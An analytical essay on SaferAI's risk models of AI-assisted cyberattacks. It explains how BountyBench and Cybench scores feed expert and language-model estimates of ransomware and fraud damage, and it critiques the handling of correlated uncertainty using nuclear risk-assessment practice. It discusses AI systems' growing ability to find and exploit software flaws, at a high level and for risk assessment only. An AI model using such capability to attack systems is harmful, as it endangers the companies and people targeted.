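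Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) took BountyBench's 40 flaws from 25 software systems, where finding them had earned rewards of $10 to $30,485. One flaw let any user of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, delete another user's projects. In the Detect version of the task, the AI system receives the code and two user accounts, and must find a flaw and demonstrate it. In the Exploit version it also receives a description of the flaw, and in the Patch version it must repair the code without breaking anything else. The five AI agents that Zhang and colleagues first tested each solved at most 5% of the Detect tasks, but between 32.5% and 67.5% of the Exploit tasks. Murray and colleagues use the Detect scores because Detect is the hardest version and the most relevant to the attackers they model.

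BountyBench has no reliable measure of task difficulty, and the size of the reward was a poor guide. The researchers had a language model rank the tasks in four ways: scoring each task's difficulty, estimating how long a human would need, repeatedly picking the easiest remaining task, and repeatedly picking the hardest. They merged the four lists with a Borda count, a voting method that adds up each task's positions, and compared part of the result with an expert's ranking. The final list has 47 entries, more than the 40 flaws Zhang and colleagues describe.

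### Which benchmark informs which factor

Murray and colleagues base five of the ten benchmark-dependent factors in the ransomware model for small and medium-sized companies on BountyBench, and the other five on Cybench:

| Factor | Value without AI | Benchmark | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | BountyBench | Early attack steps should affect how many groups try |
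| Attempts per group per year | 200 | BountyBench | Early attack steps should affect how often groups try |
| Initial Access | 60% | BountyBench | Tasks include flaws in public-facing software |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 50% | BountyBench | Tasks use a realistic hacking environment |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | BountyBench | Some tasks target this step |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | Cybench | Weak fit, but a few tasks involve several servers |
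| Impact (encrypting the files) | 80% | Cybench | Some tasks involve cryptography |
| Victim pays | 30% | Cybench | Weak fit, but good encryption may help in negotiations |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | Cybench | Weak fit, for the same reason |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | Cybench | Encryption affects the cost of restoring data |

The success probabilities of the five attack steps in the table multiply to about 11%. The remaining steps, such as collecting the data and sending it out, lower the overall probability to the baseline of 6.4%. The researchers did not ask how AI would change steps at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time.

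The factors combine as follows:

annual damage = groups × attempts × P(success) × (recovery cost + P(victim pays) × ransom).

The BountyBench score affects the first two terms and three steps in the third term. The Cybench score affects two steps in the third term and everything in the brackets.

The researchers acknowledge that some benchmarks are a weak match for the factors they inform. They write that the size of a ransom "may be extrinsic to the uplift model altogether", meaning that AI ability may have little to do with it. They used one benchmark per factor to keep the work manageable. With five levels of ability on each benchmark, a factor that depended on both would need 25 sets of estimates instead of five.

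### From a score to a level of ability

A score of 12.5% on BountyBench means little to a cybersecurity expert, so the researchers describe an AI system by the hardest task it can solve. They selected ten tasks from each benchmark, ranging from easy to hard, and gave five of the ten to the human experts.

Real AI systems solve some hard tasks and fail some easy ones, so they do not fit this description neatly. The best BountyBench result that the researchers knew of in October 2025 came from OpenAI's Codex CLI running the o3 model. It solved five Detect tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty. The researchers added these positions to get 113, then added positions from the bottom of the ranking until the next one would exceed that total. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 is 105 and adding 15 would make it 120, they placed the system at level 14.

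The model then counts the 14 easiest tasks as ones the system can solve, although the system had solved only two of them, and leaves out the three harder tasks it did solve. The system had three tries at each task, whereas the experts were asked to imagine AI that succeeds more than nine times in ten. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect. Any error in it affects all five BountyBench factors.

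The version based on human estimates has a further problem. None of the five tasks given to the experts is at position 14, so the researchers looked for the hardest one below it. They chose a flaw in the program LibreChat and gave its position as 13, but their table of selected tasks lists it at 16. If the table is right, the researchers should have chosen the task at position 3 under their own rule, and the human estimates for October 2025 are based on a more capable AI system than they should be.

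For Cybench, the researchers credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with solving about 20 of the 42 tasks in the benchmark's online repository, which has two more tasks than the original paper. They set the model's level at the nearest lower task for which they had estimates, which was the 19th for the language-model estimates and the 11th for the human ones.

### Asking nine experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part all worked on the ransomware model for small and medium-sized companies. A typical question was how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a certain step if it had full access to an AI system that could solve a given benchmark task but none harder. The researchers encouraged the experts to consider what else such a system could do, not only the skills needed for that task.

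Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lay within that range. With ten factors and five levels of ability, that made 50 sets of answers in each round. The experts first worked alone and then discussed their answers in an online workshop moderated by "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The experts then answered again, and the model uses these second answers. The process can take up to a month of part-time work for one model.

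In the workshops, the experts had to reason well beyond the benchmark. When estimating the number of criminal groups, some argued that technical skill was not the main obstacle for newcomers. LockBit, a large ransomware operator, had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from each affiliate, a barrier that AI does not remove. For Initial Access, the experts agreed that AI able to solve only the easy tasks would hardly help, but that AI able to solve the hard ones could push the success rate close to 100%. They disagreed widely about extortion, because coding skill is a poor indicator of negotiating skill.

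The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and the disagreement over quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no obvious limit. Estimates based on BountyBench rose more steeply from the easiest task to the hardest than those based on Cybench. This may be because BountyBench is more relevant to the factors it was used to estimate, or because its selected tasks cover a wider range of difficulty.

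Some answers suggest that the questions were hard to follow. One expert gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same value at all five levels of ability. The plausible ranges also reflected uncertainty inconsistently. If experts adjusted for disagreement, they would give wider ranges the further they were from the group's average. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

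### One language model in five roles

Nine models need thousands of estimates, far more than a panel of experts could supply, so Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of human experts for the other eight scenarios. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) investigates the same approach and gives the similar reason that organisations rarely have the budget to reconvene a panel when someone challenges an assumption.

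The researchers wrote five personas for the model: a network defence specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst, and a software developer concerned with security standards. Each description includes a background and a bias. The defence specialist, for example, has ten years of experience detecting intruders and tends to give conservative estimates of attackers' abilities. The researchers intended the personas to produce varied opinions, although one underlying model generated all the answers.

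For each estimate, the model receives a persona, the baseline value and a description of the benchmark task. It breaks the task into steps, assesses their difficulty, makes a first estimate, considers what its range would imply, and gives a final answer. The process has one round because a second did not improve the estimates in early trials. A human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

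The researchers tested the method on the ransomware model that the human experts had worked on. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantity estimates were as much as 70% lower. If the number of groups and the number of attempts are both 70% lower, their product is 91% lower.

The language model's risk estimates also sometimes fell as the tasks got harder, while the human experts' combined estimate rose steadily. The estimates should never fall, because an AI that can solve a harder task is assumed to be able to solve all the easier ones. The language model may have responded to how relevant a particular task seemed to the attack step, or the difficulty ranking may have been wrong.

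### The results

With AI at the level of October 2025, estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in the first scenario, invoice fraud by an amateur. The estimates were higher still in the "saturated" setting, where AI could solve the hardest selected tasks on both benchmarks. No single kind of factor explained the increase across the scenarios. These comparisons rest on the language model's estimates because the human experts covered only one scenario.

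The estimated risk fell in only two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The language model wrote in its explanations that the AI of the time would hinder skilled attackers and might mislead them. But part of the fall is unrelated to AI, because the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

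For quantities such as the number of attackers, the mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6, so narrowing the range can change the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. With a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40, the mean is 13.5. If the range shrinks to between 7 and 13, the estimated number of attackers falls by about a quarter, to 10.

For the ransomware model that both groups worked on, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the language model's. The difference could exceed a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues conclude that the results for the other scenarios may be systematically too low.

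Even the language model's own range for this scenario is very wide. At the October 2025 level, its most likely value for annual damage is about $103 million, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. In the saturated setting, the most likely value is $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The change between the two settings is small compared with the uncertainty within each.

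The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but they think the models can still help with relative questions, such as which risks or attack steps deserve attention first. This distinction is reasonable because an error that raises two estimates by the same proportion distorts any total that includes them but doesn't change their ranking. The ranking may not hold when one factor is based on BountyBench and the other on Cybench, because the errors in the two may differ.

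### Does the saturated setting describe current AI?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, solved about a fifth of the Cybench tasks. In April 2026 Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. According to *Section 3*, a set of online notes on the document's cybersecurity results, Mythos Preview solved every task it was given on the first attempt. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 tasks and left out the rest for technical reasons. AI World reports that the company had already described Cybench as "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" when it released an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

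BountyBench results are much less complete. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* database covers ten AI agents and 24 tasks but has results for only 28% of the possible combinations. Murray and colleagues used 12.5% as the best Detect score, but that figure dates from 2025 and is weak evidence of how 2026 models would perform. To match the saturated setting, an AI system would have to find every flaw in their ranking, including the hardest, which lets an attacker run code on a machine that uses PyTorch Lightning.

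Other evidence suggests that current AI is at or near that level. The Detect tasks involve finding flaws in real software, and AI World reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious ones, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete reliably. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. According to the news site The Decoder, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. The saturated setting therefore describes AI in December 2026 better than the October 2025 setting does, although only a full set of Detect results could confirm this for BountyBench.

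A high score on either benchmark would also be less worrying if AI developers had trained on its tasks, which Murray and colleagues note can saturate a benchmark. The flaws in BountyBench are public, so a model may have seen a description of them. For this reason, the flaws that Mythos Preview found in other software are better evidence of ability.

An AI system that saturates Cybench by solving every task has at least the ability that the experts imagined at the highest level. If they judged that level correctly, their estimates are a lower limit for the factors that depend on that ability. The benchmark can also still distinguish between weaker systems, which is useful because the models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI, while many criminals may have to use something less capable. Scores for freely available systems would show when those attackers reach a level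 that the experts have already assessed.

Cybench can no longer distinguish between the strongest systems. The research group Epoch AI found that the version of Mythos Preview released in April was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, even though many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were close to saturated. If two systems solve every Cybench task, the ransomware model assigns them the same values for all five Cybench factors, however much they differ in practice.

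The experts were told to imagine AI that would usually fail at anything harder than the named task. That assumption no longer holds for current systems when the named task is the hardest in the benchmark, and nobody knows how far their ability exceeds that task. This extra capability could raise the probability of spreading through a network, the probability of encrypting the files and the cost of recovery together, while the Cybench score stays at 100%.

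## The view that conditioning on the shared score is enough

SaferAI's researchers knew that one benchmark score would inform several factors and that the steps of an attack tend to succeed or fail together, so they built these links into the structure of their models. The score comes first, and the factors that depend on it follow from its value. Experts estimate the probability of each attack step given success at the previous one, and each run of the simulation uses the same expert's estimates for every factor. If this structure captures the important links, nobody has to estimate a correlation for each pair of factors, and bad estimates of those correlations could do more harm than good.

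### The score as a parent node

Murray and colleagues represent each scenario as a Bayesian network, which is a graph of variables in which each depends directly only on its parents. Arrows run from parent nodes to their children, and a node without parents is called a root. The probability of any combination of values is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ given its parents) × … × P(xₙ given its parents).

This structure reduces the number of probabilities an analyst has to supply. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, so without structure the analyst would need 1,023 probabilities. If one variable is the parent of the other nine and there are no other arrows, the analyst needs only 19, one for the parent and two for each child.

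In the ransomware model, the two benchmark scores are roots, and each has five of the AI-dependent factors as children. While a score is uncertain, its children are correlated, because a high value for one suggests a high score, which suggests high values for the others. Once the analyst knows the score, learning one child's value gives no further information about the rest, unless something else connects them.

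Fault trees can also include shared causes, such as the empty air tank at Browns Ferry, which disabled all four valves outright. A parent node in a Bayesian network, however, can have many values and can make its children more likely without making them certain. This suits AI ability, because a better AI system raises the chance of success at several steps but guarantees none of them.

In their methods paper, Murray and colleagues compare the network with other tools. They consider fault trees and event trees transparent but less good at handling shared causes and uncertain inputs. Attack graphs, which map possible routes through a computer system, become unwieldy and often require strong independence assumptions. Models that follow an attack through time need figures that researchers rarely observe. They therefore keep small trees for the steps of an attack and embed them in a network.

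The network also helps when two routes to the same goal share a step. Suppose that deception gets an attacker into 30% of businesses and a software exploit into 50%, independently, and that malicious code then runs in half of the businesses entered. The two routes succeed 15% and 25% of the time, and combining them under an OR gate as if they were independent gives about 36%. But if the code would fail at a given business whichever way the attacker got in, the correct figure is 32.5%, because the attacker enters 65% of businesses by at least one route and the code runs in half of those. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the shared step once.

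They give the attacker's skill as an example of a shared cause that an analyst can add as a parent. In the cyberattack models, however, the scenario fixes only the general type of attacker, and the models have no node for differences in skill between crews.

### Other support for Bayesian networks in 2026

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have also recommended Bayesian networks for this kind of risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the thresholds at which AI developers say a model's hacking ability requires additional safeguards. Most were yes-or-no cut-offs with vague terms such as "meaningful" uplift. The paper proposes a network that would estimate the probability of crossing a threshold from benchmark results, security tests, crime data and expert opinion.

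One advantage of such a network is that evidence about one variable can change the estimates for others. If incident reports showed that attackers using AI were breaching companies more often than expected, an analyst could use the network to raise the estimate of the AI's ability, and with it the estimates for later steps. The analyst can also treat an expert's opinion as a set number of observations, so that real data gradually outweigh it.

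Jackson, Raman and colleagues note that analysts have built Bayesian networks with little data for problems such as ecological damage, ship collisions, and accidents that spread from one unit of a chemical plant to another. These examples are good evidence that the method is practical when data are scarce, but weaker evidence that its probabilities are accurate, since rare accidents offer few chances to check them.

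The white paper also presents Bayesian networks as an alternative to Monte Carlo simulation, which it says typically needs established historical data. SaferAI's models use both. The network specifies which factors depend on which, the simulation calculates the result, and expert estimates replace historical data.

Jackson and colleagues, writing with several SaferAI researchers, make a similar case for networks in their report of a later expert workshop. They contrast networks with simpler models of cyber risk that often treat variables as independent or only weakly correlated. They also describe two limits that matter for shared scores. The first is that arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop. If a type of attack pays well, more criminals may try it, companies may improve their defences, and the success rate may then fall. A network for a single year cannot represent that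 feedback without extensions.

The other limit is the number of probabilities required. A node with two yes-or-no parents needs a probability for each of four combinations, and one with ten parents needs 1,024. This is one reason SaferAI's models connect each factor to a single benchmark.

The same problem arises in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses a Bayesian network to describe errors among language models that pass messages to one another. Suppose model A sends an answer to B and C, which both repeat it to D. If A is wrong one time in ten, B and C are both wrong one time in ten, but multiplying their separate error rates would wrongly put that chance at one in a hundred. An exact calculation needs a joint table for D's parents, which doubles in size with every parent added, and shared ancestors such as A require further joint tables. The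 working version of the method passes forward one risk figure for each language model instead of keeping the joint model, so even researchers who write down a full network may not use all of it in their calculations.

### Known and uncertain scores

A known score is a constant, so it cannot make two factors rise and fall together, even if both depend on it. SaferAI's published results use fixed scores throughout, so they do not include uncertainty about the scores.

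Now suppose that the assessment is about next year, when attackers will have either a weak AI system or a strong one, with even odds. An attack has five steps. Each succeeds with probability 0.2 if the AI is weak and 0.6 if it is strong, and the steps are otherwise independent. If the computer draws the AI's ability once per run and uses it for all five steps, the average probability that the attack succeeds is

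(0.2⁵ + 0.6⁵) / 2 ≈ 0.039.

If it draws the ability separately for each step, every step has an average probability of 0.4, and the result is

0.4⁵ ≈ 0.010.

Separate draws therefore understate the risk by a factor of almost four. Murray and colleagues avoid this by drawing the root nodes first in their simulation, then each child given its parent's value. This method needs no correlation figure or copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one with a chosen dependence.

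For alternative routes, the error is in the other direction. If an attacker can try two routes and needs only one to work, the chance of success is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, with the weak AI and 1 − 0.4², or 0.84, with the strong one. The average is 0.60. Drawing the AI's ability separately for each route gives 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, which is too high because in some runs a strong draw on one route makes up for a weak draw on the other.

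A single draw per run solves the problem for one benchmark, but the ransomware model uses two. Three of its AI-dependent steps are based on BountyBench and two on Cybench. Apply the weak-or-strong example to these five steps, and suppose that the computer draws the two scores separately. The result is

(0.2³ + 0.6³) / 2 × (0.2² + 0.6²) / 2 ≈ 0.022,

which is little more than half the correct figure. An AI system that does well on one hacking benchmark will probably do well on the other, so a forecast with two uncertain scores needs a parent above both of them, such as general hacking ability. Murray and colleagues suggest a variable of this kind for future work, though for a different purpose: combining evidence from several benchmarks to estimate one factor.

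The analyst also has to decide what a distribution over scores represents. Murray and colleagues say it could represent uncertainty about the AI's ability or different attackers using different AI systems. The average result is the same in both cases, but the range differs. If everyone will use the same AI and nobody knows which, the true success rate is either 0.03% or 7.8%. If half the attempts use the weak AI and half use the strong one, the overall rate is 3.9%, with no uncertainty. A simulation that draws one ability per run gives the right range for the first case but too wide a range for the second.

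The parent node can be uncertain even when the benchmark result is known, because the researchers had to convert an irregular list of solved tasks into a single level. They placed the best system of October 2025 at level 14 on BountyBench, but a higher or lower level might also have been reasonable. Giving the node a distribution over several levels would carry this uncertainty into all five factors together. The structure already allows this, so it would be an easy improvement.

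### Conditioning on the previous step

The shared score is not the only reason why attack steps may succeed together. Some crews are more skilled than others, and some companies are easier to attack. SaferAI's models allow for such links through conditional probabilities. For three steps, the general rule is

P(all succeed) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2).

This is correct whatever the dependence between the steps. Murray and colleagues use a shorter version, in which the last term is P(3 given 2). They reason that conditioning each step on the one before is enough, because an attack that fails at any step fails altogether.

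The conclusion does not follow from that premise alone. It holds if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones. For example, an attacker who is running malicious code on a company's computers must already have got in, so conditioning on the second step also conditions on the first. But an attacker might use a stolen password to spread to a second machine without gaining administrator rights on the first machine, so success at spreading would not show whether the earlier step had succeeded. The shorter rule can also hold if the earlier steps add no information beyond what the previous step gives.

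A hypothetical example can show how large the error is when neither condition holds. Among crews with the same benchmark score, half are skilled and half are clumsy. A skilled crew succeeds at each of three steps with probability 0.6, and a clumsy one with probability 0.2. For any one crew, the steps are independent, and the crew can succeed at a later step even if it failed at an earlier one.

Each success makes it more likely that the crew is skilled, raising the probability from 50% at the start to 75% after one success and 90% after two. The chance of success at the third step is therefore 0.56 for a crew known to have succeeded at both earlier steps, but 0.50 for a crew known only to have succeeded at the second.

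| Third step estimated from | Probability of third step | Probability that all three succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Both earlier steps | 0.56 | 0.112 |
| The previous step only | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| No earlier step | 0.40 | 0.064 |

Conditioning on the previous step removes three quarters of the error from assuming independence. The gap widens in longer attacks. With five steps, the correct answer is 0.039, conditioning on the previous step gives 0.025, and independence gives 0.010.

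The error depends on how experts understand the question. If they are told that malicious code is already running and asked to estimate the chance of gaining administrator rights, they will probably imagine a crew that has succeeded at everything so far. Their answers are then the right conditional probabilities, even though the formula includes only one earlier step. Researchers could remove the doubt with almost no extra work by asking about attackers who have succeeded at every earlier step.

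The wording is a greater concern for the language model's estimates, which supply the results for eight of the nine scenarios. In their published prompt, Murray and colleagues tell the model that success varies with the attacker's skill and the target's defences, and ask for "the mean success probability across all these varied attempts." The prompt's fixed text does not mention success at earlier steps, although it includes a space for assumptions about the particular step. Unless those assumptions specify that the earlier steps succeeded, the natural answer in the example is 0.4 for each step, and the product is 0.064.

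Even with perfect wording, the models leave out some dependencies. Murray and colleagues do not allow for partial success, so an attacker who gets in but leaves traces counts as successful, although the traces may make later detection more likely or change the cost of recovery. Within a step, the models combine alternative techniques with the OR formula for independent events. If companies that train their staff to recognise deception also tend to repair their software promptly, that formula will overstate the attacker's chances.

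The models contain only the probabilities needed to calculate overall success, so an analyst cannot use them to answer every question that a full Bayesian network could be used to answer. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the models do not give the chance of success at any one step given success at any other. This rules out some of the reasoning from an observed outcome to its likely causes that Jackson, Raman and colleagues consider a benefit of Bayesian networks.

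### Drawing from one expert at a time

Experts may disagree about AI in general, not just about particular factors. An expert who thinks AI is very useful to criminals may give high estimates for the number of groups, the number of attempts and every step of the attack. If the computer took the number of groups from this expert and the success rate from a sceptic, it would produce a combination neither believes.

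Murray and colleagues prevent this by choosing one expert at random for each run, with equal odds, and drawing all the factors from that expert's distributions. The result is a mixture of the experts' separate views of the risk. This preserves the link between factors that comes from disagreement among the experts, without anyone having to estimate it directly.

The law of total covariance shows what the procedure includes and what it leaves out. For two factors X and Y,

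Cov(X, Y) = Cov(expert's mean for X, expert's mean for Y) + average of Cov(X, Y) within each expert.

The first term is positive if experts who estimate one factor high also tend to estimate the other high. Drawing from one expert at a time captures this term fully. The second term measures how much each expert's errors on the two factors vary together. The simulation sets it to zero by drawing the factors independently within each expert's ranges.

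Take two experts and two attack steps. The first expert thinks that the success probability of each step is either 0.1 or 0.5, with even odds, so the mean is 0.3. The second thinks that it is either 0.3 or 0.7, with a mean of 0.5. Suppose also that each expert would be wrong in the same direction about both steps. The estimated probability that both steps succeed then depends on how the computer draws the values:

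| How the computer draws the two values | Average probability that both steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Separately, from any expert | 0.16 |
| Separately, from the same expert | 0.17 |
| Together, from the same expert | 0.21 |

Disagreement between the experts accounts for 0.01 of the total covariance of 0.05, and errors shared within each expert's own estimates account for the other 0.04. Drawing from one expert at a time therefore captures a fifth of the covariance in this example. It would capture a larger share if the experts disagreed more or if each were less uncertain.

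An expert has good reason to expect their errors to be correlated across factors. Suppose one of the nine experts is unsure how much an AI system at level 14 can do outside the benchmark. If it can do more than the expert thinks, their estimates for getting in, running malicious code and gaining administrator rights are probably all too low. The expert may know this, but the questionnaire has a separate range for each factor and no place to record the correlation.

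Disagreement among the experts also doesn't measure any error they all share. If all nine read too much into BountyBench, their estimates may agree closely and still be too high. This problem is more serious in the eight scenarios without human experts. Murray and colleagues found that the language model's five personas disagreed less than the human experts did, and suggested that the personas may be too similar. In those scenarios, drawing from one persona at a time probably captures even less of the dependence.

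### The reasons for leaving out copulas

A copula could add the missing dependence within each expert's estimates. Murray and colleagues recognise that copulas are useful when factors move together and nobody can identify the cause. They left copulas out of the cyberattack models for simplicity, and when they can name a shared cause, they prefer to represent it as a parent node.

Conditioning only on the shared score has the practical advantage of simplicity. Each expert already gives 50 sets of answers in each round. A correlation for every pair of the ten AI-dependent factors would add 45 more figures, with few data to check them. Jackson and colleagues warn in their workshop report that the uncertainty of such additional parameters can defeat the purpose of including them. Murray and colleagues rejected detailed trees of attack routes out of a similar concern, since fitting many conditional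 dependencies to sparse data can give precise-looking results that reflect little more than noise. They also try to choose steps that depend on each other as little as possible.

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI do not claim that the remaining factors are independent. They list the unmeasured link between the probability of success and the number of attackers as a limitation, and suggest that future models could split the factors into smaller parts and include more such links.

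Suppose an attack's success rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, and 10 groups attempt it in the first case and 20 in the second. If each group makes one attempt, the expected number of successes is (10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.6) / 2 = 7. Drawing the two factors independently gives 15 × 0.4 = 6. The analyst could represent the link with an arrow from the success rate to the number of groups, but the experts would then have to estimate the number of groups at several success rates.

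Simplicity is a convincing reason not to ask experts for 45 correlations, but a much less convincing reason not to add one parent node for a cause that affects many factors, such as how far the benchmark overstates or understates real hacking ability. Adding the node would require a distribution for it and an estimate of its effect on each factor, but not a separate figure for every pair of factors.

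Leaving out a correlation also sets its value, because the simulation then treats it as zero. Jackson and colleagues write that the assumption of independence is "rarely justified" in AI risk models, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection. A shared score accounts for this link only to the extent that it measures the underlying ability, and two AI systems at the same BountyBench level may still differ in both skills. If the true correlation between two factors that remains after conditioning on the score is above 0.15, a rough guess of 0.3 is closer to it than zero.

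## The view that correlated estimates must be sampled together

An analyst's estimates of two valves' failure rates can share the same error even if the valves fail independently. George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan made this point about nuclear risk assessment in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). If an analyst takes the failure rates of two identical valves from the same records, there is only one uncertain number, so a simulation should draw it once per run and use it for both valves. By the same reasoning, a simulation of AI-assisted crime should sample together the factors that experts infer from one benchmark, even if the benchmark score is certain.

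### One failure rate for two valves

Suppose water stops flowing only if two valves of the same type both stick shut. The valves don't share a power supply, a room or a maintenance crew. Few plants have used this type, and the analyst thinks such valves stick either one time in 1,000 or 19 times in 1,000, and considers the two rates equally likely. The average rate is 10 in 1,000.

Multiplying the averages gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for the failure of both. But the two valves have the same failure rate, whatever it is, so the correct probability is

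(0.001² + 0.019²) / 2 ≈ 0.00018.

The first valve's failure is evidence about valves of this type, although it has no effect on the second valve. An analyst who learns of it should be 95% confident that the higher rate is the true one and raise the probability that the second valve sticks from 0.01 to 0.018. This is called state-of-knowledge correlation because the link is between the estimates rather than the valves.

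The general result follows from the definition of variance. Let X be the uncertain failure probability. For any given value of X the valves fail independently, so both fail with probability X², and the analyst needs the mean of X². Since

Var(X) = E[(X − E[X])²] = E[X²] − 2E[X]E[X] + E[X]² = E[X²] − E[X]²,

the mean has the same form as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula for programs:

E[X²] = E[X]² + Var(X).

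Separate draws give only the first term, E[X]². The missing term is the variance of X, which cannot be negative, so separate draws for identical components never overstate the mean.

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) applies this formula to Apostolakis and Kaplan's data for two motor-operated valves, each with a mean failure probability of 0.0015. When the valves' failure probabilities are drawn separately, the mean probability that both fail is 2.3 in a million. Using the same draw for both valves raises it to 6 in a million, or 2.7 times as high. Separate draws also make the variance of the result about 50 times too small, and the standard deviation about seven times too small.

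The size of the effect depends on how uncertain the rate is. Analysts often describe a failure rate with a lognormal distribution and state its width as an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rate's logarithm, the error factor is exp(1.645σ). The mean of X is exp(μ + σ²/2) and the mean of X² is exp(2μ + 2σ²), so

E[X²] / E[X]² = exp(σ²).

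For n identical components that must all fail, the ratio is exp(n(n − 1)σ²/2).

| Error factor | Increase in the mean, two components | Increase in the mean, three components |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 times | 3.8 times |
| 5 | 2.6 times | 18 times |
| 10 | 7.1 times | about 360 times |

The last figure should not be taken literally, because it depends on extremely high failure rates in the far tail of the distribution. Other distributions give smaller effects. *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis* (Deng, 2018) used gamma distributions with average data from US plants. Ignoring the correlation understated the joint failure probability of two pumps by a factor of three and that of two emergency diesel generators by about 1.5. The effect was larger for the pumps because their failure rate was more uncertain relative to its mean.

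If two positively correlated factors are lognormal, sampling them together rather than separately raises the mean and upper percentiles of their product but leaves the median unchanged. An analyst who reports only the median could therefore conclude that the correlation makes no difference.

### What nuclear practice requires

The NRC usually compares the mean of a plant's estimated risk with its acceptance guidelines, so an understated mean can make a plant appear to pass when it should not. Under NUREG-1855, the NRC's guide to uncertainty (Drouin et al.), the analyst first groups all the basic events whose probabilities come from the same data and gives the group a single distribution. In each run, the computer draws one value from that distribution and uses it for every event in the group.

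These groups differ from those in a beta-factor model, which contain components that may fail together. A common-cause group might contain the pumps of one cooling system, while a state-of-knowledge group might contain every pump of that type in the plant, even pumps that no single fire or flood could reach together, because their failure rates are all estimated from the same records. A plant model needs both kinds of group, since accounting for one correlation does not account for the other.

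The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society publish a joint standard for probabilistic risk assessments, with three levels of rigour. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) quotes the requirements for the upper two. At the highest level, analysts must calculate the mean frequency of core damage by simulation and include the correlation between estimates. At the middle level, they must estimate that mean and account for the correlation "when significant". Under the NRC's guide, analysts at the lowest level can use a single best value for each input if the correlation is unimportant, but otherwise must meet the middle level's requirements.

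EPRI gives thresholds for when the correlation matters. If an analyst will tolerate a 10% error in the mean, and each affected cut set contains two correlated failures with an error factor of 3, those cut sets can contribute up to about 18% of the total risk. The formula above gives the same limit, because a 56% increase in 18% of the risk raises the total by 10%. The limit falls to about 2% if the error factor is 10, and to about 3% if the error factor is still 3 but each cut set contains three correlated failures.

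An analyst can also neglect the correlation if no important cut set contains two events from the same group. Drouin and colleagues point out that checking this may take longer than including the correlation, so they prefer to include it from the start. EPRI also reluctantly accepts an estimate of the effect from a study of a similar plant.

In the whole-plant models that EPRI surveyed, sampling correlated estimates together usually had a small effect, partly because common-cause failures often contribute more to the risk. An exception is the rupture of several valves that separate the high-pressure reactor from low-pressure pipes, where the cut set consists largely of failures whose rates come from the same data.

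Ignoring the correlation can also cause software to discard cut sets that belong in the model. Programs normally drop cut sets below some frequency, such as once in a billion years, to keep the calculation manageable, and a frequency calculated without the correlation may be too low. Sampling correlated events separately can also make the final range too narrow when the events are in different cut sets. The mean of the sum is still correct in that case, but high values in one cut set offset low values in another too often.

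### Mapping error as a shared cause

The factors in the ransomware model are connected in a similar way to identical valves, because experts estimated five of them from a level of ability on BountyBench and the other five from a level on Cybench. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that there is no objective data linking a benchmark score to the change in a risk factor, so each estimate depends on an expert's view of what the benchmark result means.

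Suppose an expert believes that AI able to solve the hardest Cybench tasks would be nearly as effective inside a real company. The tasks involve small systems with deliberate flaws, and no security team tries to stop the attack. If the skill carries over less well than the expert thinks, the estimates for spreading through a network and encrypting the files will both be too high, even if the benchmark score is exact. The estimates for the ransom and the cost of recovery may also be too high.

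Applying the nuclear argument to mapping error extends that argument, although some researchers on AI risk have come close to doing this. The "massive common cause" that Murray and colleagues describe is the failure to draw out an AI system's full ability, which makes the score itself wrong. Touzet and colleagues criticise published work on AI risk for tending to overlook dependence between probabilities. They call for better methods of handling dependence and for validated mappings from laboratory tests to real-world risk, but list these as separate priorities.

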